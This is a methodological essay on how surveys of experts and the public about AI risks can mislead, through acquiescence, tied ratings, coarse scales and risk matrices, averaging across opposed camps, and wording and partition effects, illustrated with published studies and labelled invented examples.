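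The survey's design invited agreement because all 50 statements recommended a precaution, so someone who agreed by habit would give the same answers as a committed supporter of safety. Few people would reject some of the statements as worded, such as those calling for "appropriate safety restrictions" or "adequate measures" against espionage. The general call for restrictions scored 1.8, but two specific ways of limiting a release, staged deployment and access only through an online interface, scored 1.3 and 1.2. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, though they see the result as a useful foundation for more detailed rules.

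Fast answers are weaker evidence of low effort. The median respondent took 11 minutes and the average respondent rated about 45 statements, which leaves under 15 seconds per statement, including reading definitions. That is too little time to think through how an audit should work, but specialists may have settled their views long before the survey.

Several details point to real agreement. 25.5% of respondents chose "I don't know" for enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, and 16.2% opposed the rule that labs should not deploy models much more capable than existing ones. People who agreed with everything by habit would have done neither. The researchers had also chosen people who work on AI safety and governance, who would be expected to favour most precautions.

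Estimates from other surveys also suggest that acquiescence alone did not create the majority. In the 2025 replication, the gap between opposite wordings was about 12 points on the worse platform, so acquiescence raised agreement with each statement by about 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from 85.2% leaves 79%, and subtracting the 21 points from the FBI question still leaves 64%. These corrections come from members of the public judging factual claims, so they may not fit experts judging recommendations, but the effect would have to be far stronger among the experts to account for the majority.

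The survey is therefore good evidence that these specialists broadly supported the practices. Because they could agree with every practice without choosing among them, it is poor evidence of which ones mattered most to them. Asking a random half of the panel about the reverse of each statement would have shown how much of the agreement was habit.

### Do experts and executives do this too?

None of the experiments on wording or tied ratings recruited AI researchers or security executives, so applying their results to those groups is an inference. Saris and colleagues list three explanations for acquiescence: politeness, deference to a researcher of higher status, and satisficing (answering with little effort). Chief executives have little reason to defer to a pollster. Lack of time seems a more likely cause, and it can affect people at any level of expertise.

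Education doesn't prevent tied ratings. In *Improving Value Ratings*, Beatty, Martin and colleagues had university students in four countries rate nine personal values on a nine-point scale. Among those who received only the rating task, the share who gave more than half of the values the same score ranged from 17.9% in France to 49.8% in the United States. The students completed the questionnaire in class and few refused, so some may not have been very motivated.

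Surveys that recruit executives through paid online panels may also attract people who aren't executives. The replication of Hill and Roberts suggests that some people claim a rare qualification they don't have and then answer carelessly. "Chief information security officer" is also a rare title, and claiming it is probably profitable if a panel pays extra for it. Sponsors can reduce this risk by checking job titles against employer records or inviting people from a professional body's membership list.

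Genuine executives may have reasons to exaggerate. An executive risks nothing by answering "extremely concerned", while a security chief who rates ransomware as a minor worry could look negligent after an attack. Executives who think this way will rate every risk they are responsible for near the top of the scale. This explanation is plausible, but the Schuett survey offers some evidence against a simple version of it. Agreement was very high even though the organisers promised anonymity and kept answers separate from names. However, people can still answer out of professional habit when a survey is anonymous.

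Respondents' employers may also have affected their answers in that survey. Staff of AGI labs agreed more on average than academics (1.54 against 1.16), even though the practices would bind their own companies. They were less supportive than other respondents of pausing the development of dangerous models and of notifying governments before a launch, but with only 25 respondents from the labs, neither difference was statistically significant.

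Commercial sponsors such as Bitdefender and PwC also have an incentive, and its effect may show in cybercrime surveys, because companies and governments use their loss estimates to argue for spending. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), show that these estimates tend to be too high. Respondents can overstate a loss without limit but can't report less than zero, so the errors don't cancel. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate for the whole US population rises by $10 billion.

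This problem arises even when the sponsor is neutral, so it is not evidence that commercial sponsors distort their results. It also doesn't affect ratings in the same way, because on a five-point scale one person in 1,000 can move an average by at most 0.004 points. Exaggeration would have to be common to affect a list of rated risks. To test whether it is, researchers would have to give similar executives the same questionnaire under different sponsors' names.

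### Repairs and their limits

Survey designers can replace agree/disagree statements with questions whose answers are specific to the item. For a risk, they can ask how likely an incident is within a year, or how much it would cost, and offer a range of likelihoods or costs as answers. Respondents then have no statement to agree with, but they can still give every risk the same rating. The General Social Survey question on children's qualities already had item-specific answers, and almost a tenth of respondents still rated all thirteen qualities alike.

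Balanced wording keeps the statements but reverses half of them. If a respondent agrees strongly (5) both that deepfakes are a serious threat and that they are not, the analyst reverses the second score to 1 and the average is 3. This removes the inflated concern, but a respondent who does the same for every risk ends up with a 3 for each one, so the risks are still rated alike. Saris and colleagues add that there is no reason to think such people belong in the middle of the scale. Reversed statements can also be harder to answer. For two of the questions about doctors, statements had a quality of 0.18 to 0.20 when worded with "rarely" and 0.37 to 0.40 when worded with "usually".

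Analysts can also work on the ratings after the survey. In within-person centring, they subtract each respondent's own average from each of that person's ratings:

centred rating = rating − respondent's average

Centring subtracts each person's average rating from their ratings. One person's ratings of 5, 4 and 3 and another's of 3, 2 and 1 both become +1, 0 and −1, which shows that the two people see the same differences between the risks. A straightliner's ratings of 4, 4 and 4 become 0, 0 and 0, because centring can't recover differences the person never expressed. If everyone rates every risk, centring lowers every risk's average by the same amount, so the gaps between risks don't change.

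Centring can change the order of the risks when people rate different ones, as the specialists in the Delphi study did, but it can also mislead. Suppose one expert rates only AI-enabled weapons and dangerous capabilities, giving both a 5, and another rates only two minor risks, giving both a 2. Centring turns all four ratings into zeros, which scores every risk as average, although the first expert may have been right to rate both risks highly. Some analysts also divide each centred rating by the spread of that person's ratings. If someone gives nearly every risk the same rating, this gives a single careless click as much weight as another person's considered use of the whole scale.

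Ranking items before rating them is meant to prevent ties. Beatty and colleagues randomly assigned students either to rate nine values straight away or to rank them, do an unrelated task and then rate them. They also sent questionnaires to the students' parents. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave more than half of the values the same score.

| Country | Students, rating only | Students, ranking first | Parents, rating only | Parents, ranking first |
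|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| France | 17.9% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| Denmark | 30.4% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Germany | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Ranking before rating cut the share of students with many ties by more than half in every country, although the French result was not statistically significant. Among parents, the drop was small and never significant. Beatty and colleagues suggest that older people may already have clear priorities, or that parents, who answered at home, had time to read the whole questionnaire before rating anything. Experienced executives answering in their own time may resemble the parents, so ranking first may help them less.

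Fewer ties also don't prove that the answers are better. People who have just ranked nine values may feel obliged to give them different scores even where they see no difference, and the unrelated task in the experiment could weaken that pressure but not remove it. Ranking 24 or 33 risks would also be far more tiring than ranking nine values, and could bring back the careless answers it was meant to prevent. Beatty and colleagues suggest that researchers test a lighter version, in which people pick only the most and least important items before rating them all.

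## General attitudes, coarse scales and averages that hide disagreement

Surveys can produce similar ratings for every risk even when respondents answer carefully. Someone may think hard about each of 24 risks and still rate them all according to a general feeling about AI, or see large differences that a five-point scale can't record. Even when people report different priorities, averaging can cancel out the differences.

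### One feeling behind many ratings

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how army officers rated their men. Officers who rated a man highly for intelligence usually rated him highly for physique, leadership and character too, more consistently than those qualities occur together in real life. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities.

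Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, described a related shortcut, the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to rate the risks lower, although they had read nothing about risks.

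If a general feeling about AI drives the answers, people who rate one risk high should rate the others high as well. Researchers check this by correlating the ratings of every pair of risks across respondents, which gives 153 correlations for 18 risks. Factor analysis then summarises them. In its simplest version, the first factor is the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible. If all k risks correlate equally, at r, the first factor's share of that variation is:

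share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 18 unrelated risks, the share is one eighteenth, or about 6%. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the share rises to 53%, so a single number per person would capture about half of the variation in the answers.

Risks can share a strong first factor and still have very different average ratings. Suppose three people rate AI-enabled weapons 5, 4 and 3, and toxic content 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is perfect and the first factor captures all the variation, yet each person rates weapons two points higher. This is possible because correlations don't depend on each risk's average rating. The first factor here is the respondent effect, each person's tendency to rate all risks high or low, and it cancels out when comparing risks. A general feeling about AI makes the average ratings more alike only when it replaces judgement about each risk. If half of every rating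 comes from the feeling and half from judgement, a 1-point difference in judgement between two risks becomes a 0.5-point difference in their ratings.

Worry about AI seems to go with worry about other things. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used latent class analysis to sort 5,255 US adults into groups with similar patterns of survey answers. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding. Rafe and colleagues see this as evidence of worldviews that shape how people perceive all kinds of danger. But people who favour the strong end of any scale would produce the same pattern.

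*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) addresses the question more directly because it uses a list of AI risks. In October 2023, 118 authors of machine-learning papers and 396 registered US voters rated 18 scenarios for likelihood and impact. The researchers looked for clusters of risks whose ratings correlated above 0.5. The impact ratings of AI taking over governments and of civilisational collapse, for example, correlated at 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters.

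Voters' likelihood ratings were linked across many more risks than experts' were. For instance, voters who rated financial meltdown as likely also tended to rate terrorism and civilisational catastrophe as likely, while experts seem to have judged the chances of such events more independently. The clusters suggest that several attitudes shaped the ratings, but they don't rule out a general one. If every pair of the 18 risks correlated at 0.3, no pair would pass the 0.5 mark, yet the first factor would still capture 34% of the variation. A factor analysis of the published data could settle whether there is a general attitude.

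Correlated ratings can also be reasonable. A war between the United States and China could bring down civilisation, so anyone who expects the war should also think collapse more likely. Some definitions overlap too. In the same survey, one question was about the impact of increases in "social or income inequality" from AI, and another was about the impact of "severe income inequality". Sensible people would answer the two alike. To separate these links from a halo effect, organisers could give a random half of the panel good news about AI that has no bearing on the listed risks, and see whether all of that half's ratings fell.

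In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, members of the public gave three AI scenarios similar ratings for personal risk. On a scale from −100 to +100, they rated AI that destroys humanity at 42, AI that leads to loneliness at 40 and AI that makes society lazy at 38. These ratings may reflect general unease about AI. But the public also thought loneliness much more likely than extinction, so some people may instead have weighed a small chance of a terrible outcome against a large chance of a milder one. The experts' ratings were further apart, at 31, 18 and 10, but so few experts rated each scenario that chance could account for the gaps.

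The evidence for a general attitude is fairly good for the public and weaker for experts. None of these studies measured how much such an attitude narrows the gaps between risk ratings.

### Large differences inside one scale point

Respondents who judge each risk separately still have to fit their judgements to the scale. In this invented example, a panel divides 100% among five levels of harm for each of two risks.

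| Level | Loss | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to zero | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Close to zero | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | $10 million | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | $1 billion | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | $1 trillion | 20% | 5% |

The mean severity of risk A is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 3.45. For risk B it is 0 + 0.10 + 1.50 + 1.60 + 0.25, which is also 3.45. The expected losses are very different:

- Risk A: 0.30 × $10 million + 0.30 × $1 billion + 0.20 × $1 trillion, or about $200 billion
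- Risk B: 0.50 × $10 million + 0.40 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $1 trillion, or about $50 billion

Level 5 accounts for over 99% of the expected loss in both cases. The other four levels barely affect a comparison of these risks in money, but they get most of the weight in the mean.

Publishing the percentages would show the difference between A and B, but not differences within a level. In the Delphi study, two experts could both put 20% on the top level even if one had in mind losses a hundred times larger than the other.

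### The dispute over risk matrices

Companies and governments often combine two coarse scales in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each risk goes into a cell, whose colour or score sets the risk's priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that these matrices can mislead their users.

One of his complaints is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category represents chances five times as high as the one before. If the impact categories also grew fivefold, two risks in the same cell could differ almost 25-fold in expected harm. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) quotes Cox's conclusion that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly selected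 pairs of hazards.

Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. In a two-by-two grid divided at a 50% chance and a $5 million loss, a risk with a 65% chance of costing $1 million is high on likelihood and low on impact, so it is rated "medium". A risk with a 40% chance of costing $3.5 million is low on both, so it is rated "low". But the second risk has the larger expected loss, $1.4 million compared with $650,000.

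Such errors are more common when likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox showed that ranking risks at random can then be better than ranking them with the matrix, a result that the blog Eight to Late (2009) sums up as "worse than useless". AI risks seem to follow this pattern. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, both experts and voters considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much higher in impact.

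People also tend to avoid extreme scores, which pushes ratings even closer together. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists this tendency, called centring bias, among the known faults of risk matrices. The magazine summarises a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices as best practice.

Risk managers who defend matrices reply that a matrix is mainly a tool for discussion. It keeps a workshop focused and gives people a common way to present their reasons, which may matter more than the final score. They also object that Cox's examples defined the categories poorly, and that better definitions would prevent some of the errors. Cox himself called only for caution and for careful explanation of the judgements built into a matrix.

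The defenders have a point about workshops, where people can explain why they put a risk in a particular cell. Published surveys usually report the scores without those explanations. Better definitions can help people choose the right cell, but unequal risks will still share a cell as long as each one covers a wide range.

### Camps that cancel out

The ratings of opposed camps can cancel out even when the camps differ in size. Suppose a panel has 60 members who think of AI as an ordinary tool and 40 who expect it to become an independent agent. The table shows invented average ratings of three risks.

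| Risk | Tool camp (60 people) | Agent camp (40 people) | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Biased hiring decisions | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Fraud | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The three published scores are identical, but the tie depends on who took part. With 40 people from the tool camp and 60 from the agent camp, loss of control would score 3.8, fraud 3.2 and biased hiring 2.8. A reader might mistake these differences for a finding about risk, although they would come only from the change in recruitment.

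When respondents fall into opposed camps, those who worry more about loss of control worry less about biased hiring, so the two ratings correlate negatively. A general attitude makes them correlate positively. If both are present, the two effects can offset each other and leave a correlation near zero.

Field (2025) looked for camps of this kind in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements, and concludes that they cluster into two views, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

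The statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated received an average answer of 3.13 out of 5, close to neutral. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. The sample contained only ten safety researchers, and apparently only seven of them answered, since their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh. Differences between professions explain roughly a fifth of the variation in answers to this statement, so most of the disagreement is between people in the same profession.

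The evidence for two distinct camps is also thin. People who thought artificial general intelligence too distant to worry about were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only 0.33, so one answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. These answers look more like a spectrum of opinion than a split. Field's statements were about AI in general, so we can't tell from the answers whether the two sides would rank a list of risks differently.

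Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report the resulting profiles (the descriptions of risk and benefit here are simplified):

| Profile | Risks | Benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Middling | Middling | 28.8% | 45.9% |
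| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Only 30% of the scientists were either positive or sceptical, whereas most would be if a single good or bad feeling about AI drove their answers. A larger share saw both high risks and high benefits. This agrees with Brauner's finding that experts' ratings of risk and benefit are less tightly linked than the public's. However, some of the ambivalent scientists may have called every listed effect likely. The sizes of such groups also depend on the questions and on how many groups the analyst allows. *Whose AI?*, an earlier study of 2,700 US adults by Bao, Krause and colleagues, also found five segments, but one was a "tepid" group that saw slightly more benefits than risks.

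The profiles show that scientists disagree about how risky AI is, but not that they rank the risks differently, because an ambivalent and a sceptical scientist could put the same risks in the same order.

O'Donovan's own survey gives more direct evidence of different priorities. When researchers named their single biggest worry, 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. In the first group, 2% mentioned hype, compared with 10% in the second. The groups put these worries in opposite orders, as the camps in the invented table do. But most people in both groups named something else, so this split explains only a small part of why no worry dominated.

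### Ways to make the differences visible

Survey designers can tie each point on the scale to something concrete, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The impact question in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only words, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so one person's "major" may have been another's "catastrophic". Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even when given specific guidelines.

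Anchors also have to cover the harm being rated. The Delphi study asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten kinds of harm included harm to an AI. The organisers told experts to adapt the definitions for human and civil rights. Experts found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main severity chart.

Anchoring vignettes show how each person uses the scale. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2004, asked people to rate their own situation and those of invented characters. In one comparison, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs. After the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the characters, the order reversed.

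In an AI survey, researchers could ask everyone to rate the severity of deepfakes and of two hypothetical incidents, a chatbot leak that costs a hospital $5 million and a fraud that costs a bank $1 billion. Suppose Ana gives the leak a 2, deepfakes a 3 and the fraud a 4, while Ben gives the leak and deepfakes a 4 and the fraud a 5. Ben's score for deepfakes is higher, but he considers them only as severe as the leak, while Ana places them between the leak and the fraud.

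The method assumes that everyone understands the invented cases the same way and judges them by the same standard as the real risks. It would help most in surveys like the Delphi study, where different specialists rate different risks. Vignettes can't separate two risks that a person has scored equally, but they can show how wide a range one score covers. If Ben gave both the leak and the fraud a 5, the organisers would know that his 5 covers everything from $5 million to $1 billion.

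A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the harm by a fixed amount, can cover both very small and very large harms, but people often misread such scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales and 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic ones. The paper also reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, in which labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped participants understand a risk matrix better than labels from 1 to 5 did. A matrix was not always clearer than a short text.

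Analysts can undo the benefit of a logarithmic scale when they average the answers. If one expert expects a loss of $1 million and another expects $1 billion, the exponents, 6 and 9, average 7.5, which corresponds to about $32 million. The ordinary average of the losses is about $500 million. To estimate expected harm, analysts have to convert each answer to dollars before averaging, but then a single extreme answer can dominate the result.

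Organisers can also publish the full distribution of answers and separate averages for each group. They should choose the groups in advance, because comparing two groups on 24 risks at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false difference by chance. Averages for small groups are also imprecise. If the answers of seven safety researchers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, nine times the gap between the first and fifth risks in the Delphi study.

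## How wording, number format and the list itself change the answers

Publishing every answer to a survey doesn't show how much the answers depend on the question. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than by its subject. The cleanest way to measure one is to give two versions of a question to random halves of a panel. Changing the framing has doubled AI researchers' estimates in some cases and had no detectable effect in others. In a less tightly controlled experiment with the public, estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. People setting priorities most need to know whether a new wording shifts the estimates for all the risks together or changes their ranking.

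### Percentages and odds

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) estimated threats to humanity. The organisers also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. The organisers then surveyed the same graduates again, this time asking for answers in the form "1 in X" and providing a list of events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) or a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

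| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates for extinction from any cause and extinction from AI were both far lower in odds than in percentages, but the ratio between the two barely changed. Extinction from any cause was rated 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in percentages, and twice as likely in odds. This is only a weak test of whether the format changes the order of risks, because extinction from AI is one kind of extinction and can't sensibly be rated more likely than extinction from any cause.

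Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, discusses the result in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suspects that many people don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because rare events play little part in daily life. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked in an interview for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15%. Earlier polling of Americans by Rethink Priorities (2024) also suggests that people choose such numbers loosely. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

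The low numbers are not trustworthy either. The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. When the organisers later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "2%" and "1 in 30 million" could express the same opinion. To separate the effects of format and examples, researchers would need four random groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

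When he gave the interview, Karger had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. It might affect them less than the public, because many experts had settled on a number before the survey and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so a few examples of rare events seem unlikely to lower their answers drastically. But those researchers may have thought more about AI risk because they already feared it. Even a much smaller effect than the public's would still be large. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI. If the odds format divided that by only a thousandth of the factor seen among the public, it would become about 1 in 20,000.

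Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, the host Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but researchers can test formats in the same way, using rare events with known answers. A larger experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's journal article, acknowledges that even skilled forecasters have limits in predicting rare or unprecedented events.

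Format matters less for more ordinary quantities. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* asked participants to predict the results of three development economics studies and randomly varied the reference values, the units and the method of entering answers. These changes generally had little effect on the forecasts.

### Dates, tasks and causes

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and built several wording experiments into the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question was when it would be feasible to build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

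Half of the respondents estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within fixed numbers of years, for example 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. The earlier surveys had found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

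The effect may not carry over to other subjects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would be able to feel or perceive anything. Curves fitted to the answers showed no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88). The raw medians do differ late in the century. Researchers given fixed dates put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities expected it to reach 90% by then. The fixed-probability version had no "never" option, which may have made its forecasts too early.

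AI Impacts found a much larger gap when it asked about occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, but wording may not be the only cause, because the questions were also set up differently. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon's work in detail may make full automation seem further away.

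The survey also put the question of extinction in three ways, each to a different group.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

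Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not exceed the first. Yet the median answer to the second question is twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it. Some respondents may also have taken the second question to mean the chance of disaster if humans lose control. Either way, a risk listed with a cause is rated higher relative to one listed without.

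Another change of wording made no detectable difference. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition that included work on bias in AI models as an example. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who saw the definition without that example.

The survey asked respondents to rate their level of concern about eleven scenarios, not to estimate probabilities. Five scenarios received the most ratings of "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

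| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends | 79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% |

Combining the "extreme" and "substantial" concern labels can also change how scenarios rank. Suppose 50% of respondents call one scenario an extreme concern and 10% call it substantial, while 20% call a second scenario extreme and 60% call it substantial. The first scenario ranks higher on extreme concern alone, but the second ranks higher when the labels are combined, by 80% to 60%.

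### One greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to name their biggest worry in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. In the AI Impacts survey, 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability of at least 10%.

Both results can be true. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because she considers misinformation almost certain, sees it every day or works on it. If every respondent ranked existential risk second, it would get no mentions. Similarly, misinformation topped the AI Impacts list of concerns, but only 8.8% of the London answers named it. A low share of mentions, whether 8.8% for misinformation or 3.4% for extinction, doesn't show that researchers dismiss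 the risk.

The London team goes further, arguing that probability questions treat AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. It also reads the small share who named existential risk, 3.4%, as a corrective to the field of AI safety and a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. The criticism of forecasts has some merit, and Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. But asking people for one worry also hides their uncertainty, because it leaves out everything they would have ranked lower. The 3.4% is good evidence that existential risk was rarely the first worry on researchers' minds when they answered in June and July 2024, but little evidence of how likely or serious they thought it was.

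The same questionnaire also had a closed question, which asked researchers to choose from a list of possible negative impacts. Their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Only 0.9% of the open answers mentioned fraud and 1.2% security, although some worries about cybercrime probably went into the larger category of malicious use. With a list, people can choose risks they would not have thought of themselves, but not risks its designers forgot. Few designers would have listed hype, which 5.1% of the open answers mentioned.

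When a survey asks open questions, analysts write the list of risks after the answers come in. The London researchers sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. They counted "existential risk" (3.4%), "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Merged, these would reach up to 10.4%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category, and could rank second behind malicious use (10.6%). Malicious use could itself be merged with "misuse" (9.9%), whose example answer describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds much like malicious use. Together, those two could reach 20.5%. Existential risk can therefore rank second, third or sixteenth depending on how analysts group the same answers.

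### What happens when one risk becomes three

Analysts who merge categories change only the totals. When organisers split a category before the survey, respondents change their answers too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. In their explanation, people who divide 100% among several possibilities start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they believe. With n possibilities, the starting point for each is 1/n, the "ignorance prior". A simple version of the idea is:

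stated share = (1 − w) × believed share + w × (1/n)

Here w measures how strongly people tend towards equal shares, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they spread the points evenly). Suppose a panel with w = 0.5 divides 100 points among four risks according to how much harm each will cause. The organisers then replace "criminal use of AI" with separate entries for fraud, hacking and blackmail.

| Risk | Believed share | Stated share, four entries | Stated share, six entries |
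|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 40 | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| Job losses | 25 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Criminal use | 20 | 22.5 | 35.0 (three entries together) |
| Privacy loss | 15 | 20.0 | 15.8 |

If the organisers add together the scores for fraud, hacking and blackmail, criminal use rises from third place to first, although nobody's beliefs have changed. If they publish the six entries separately, those three average 11.7 points each and could all land at the bottom. In a survey where everyone picks one risk, splitting a risk can lower its entries' ranks but doesn't raise their combined total, because it only divides the votes.

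The evidence for partition dependence comes from topics other than AI. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes eliciting probabilities, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw "more than 1,000" as a single range out of five and gave it a median probability of 12%. Another group saw the same outcome split across four of the five ranges, and their probabilities for those four added up to 27%.

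Business students did the same for two stock indexes. They knew the NASDAQ fairly well, and put the probability that it would close the year at 4,000 or below at 25% when that outcome was listed as one range and 50% when it was split into three. For the Jakarta index, about which most knew nothing, the figures were 25% and 75%, exactly what they would be if every range on the list got an equal probability. Dividing each change in the answers by the change in the ignorance prior gives a rough value for w.

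| Respondents and question | Ignorance prior | Median answer | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts, their own society | 20% or 80% | 12% or 27% | 0.25 |
| Business students, NASDAQ | 25% or 75% | 25% or 50% | 0.5 |
| Business students, Jakarta index | 25% or 75% | 25% or 75% | 1.0 |

Knowledge weakens the effect, but even specialists in probability showed it. Researchers in the 1970s attributed a similar result to memory, arguing that a detailed list of reasons why a car won't start reminds people of causes they would otherwise overlook. Fox and Clemen tested that explanation by asking which business school would top the next ranking. Naming obvious candidates such as Harvard and Stanford within a single answer option did not raise the probability people gave them, but listing each school on its own line did.

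Importance weights behave the same way. In a 1988 study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb review, business students judging future jobs gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Other students, who saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", gave the two parts 0.20 and 0.24, for a total of 0.44.

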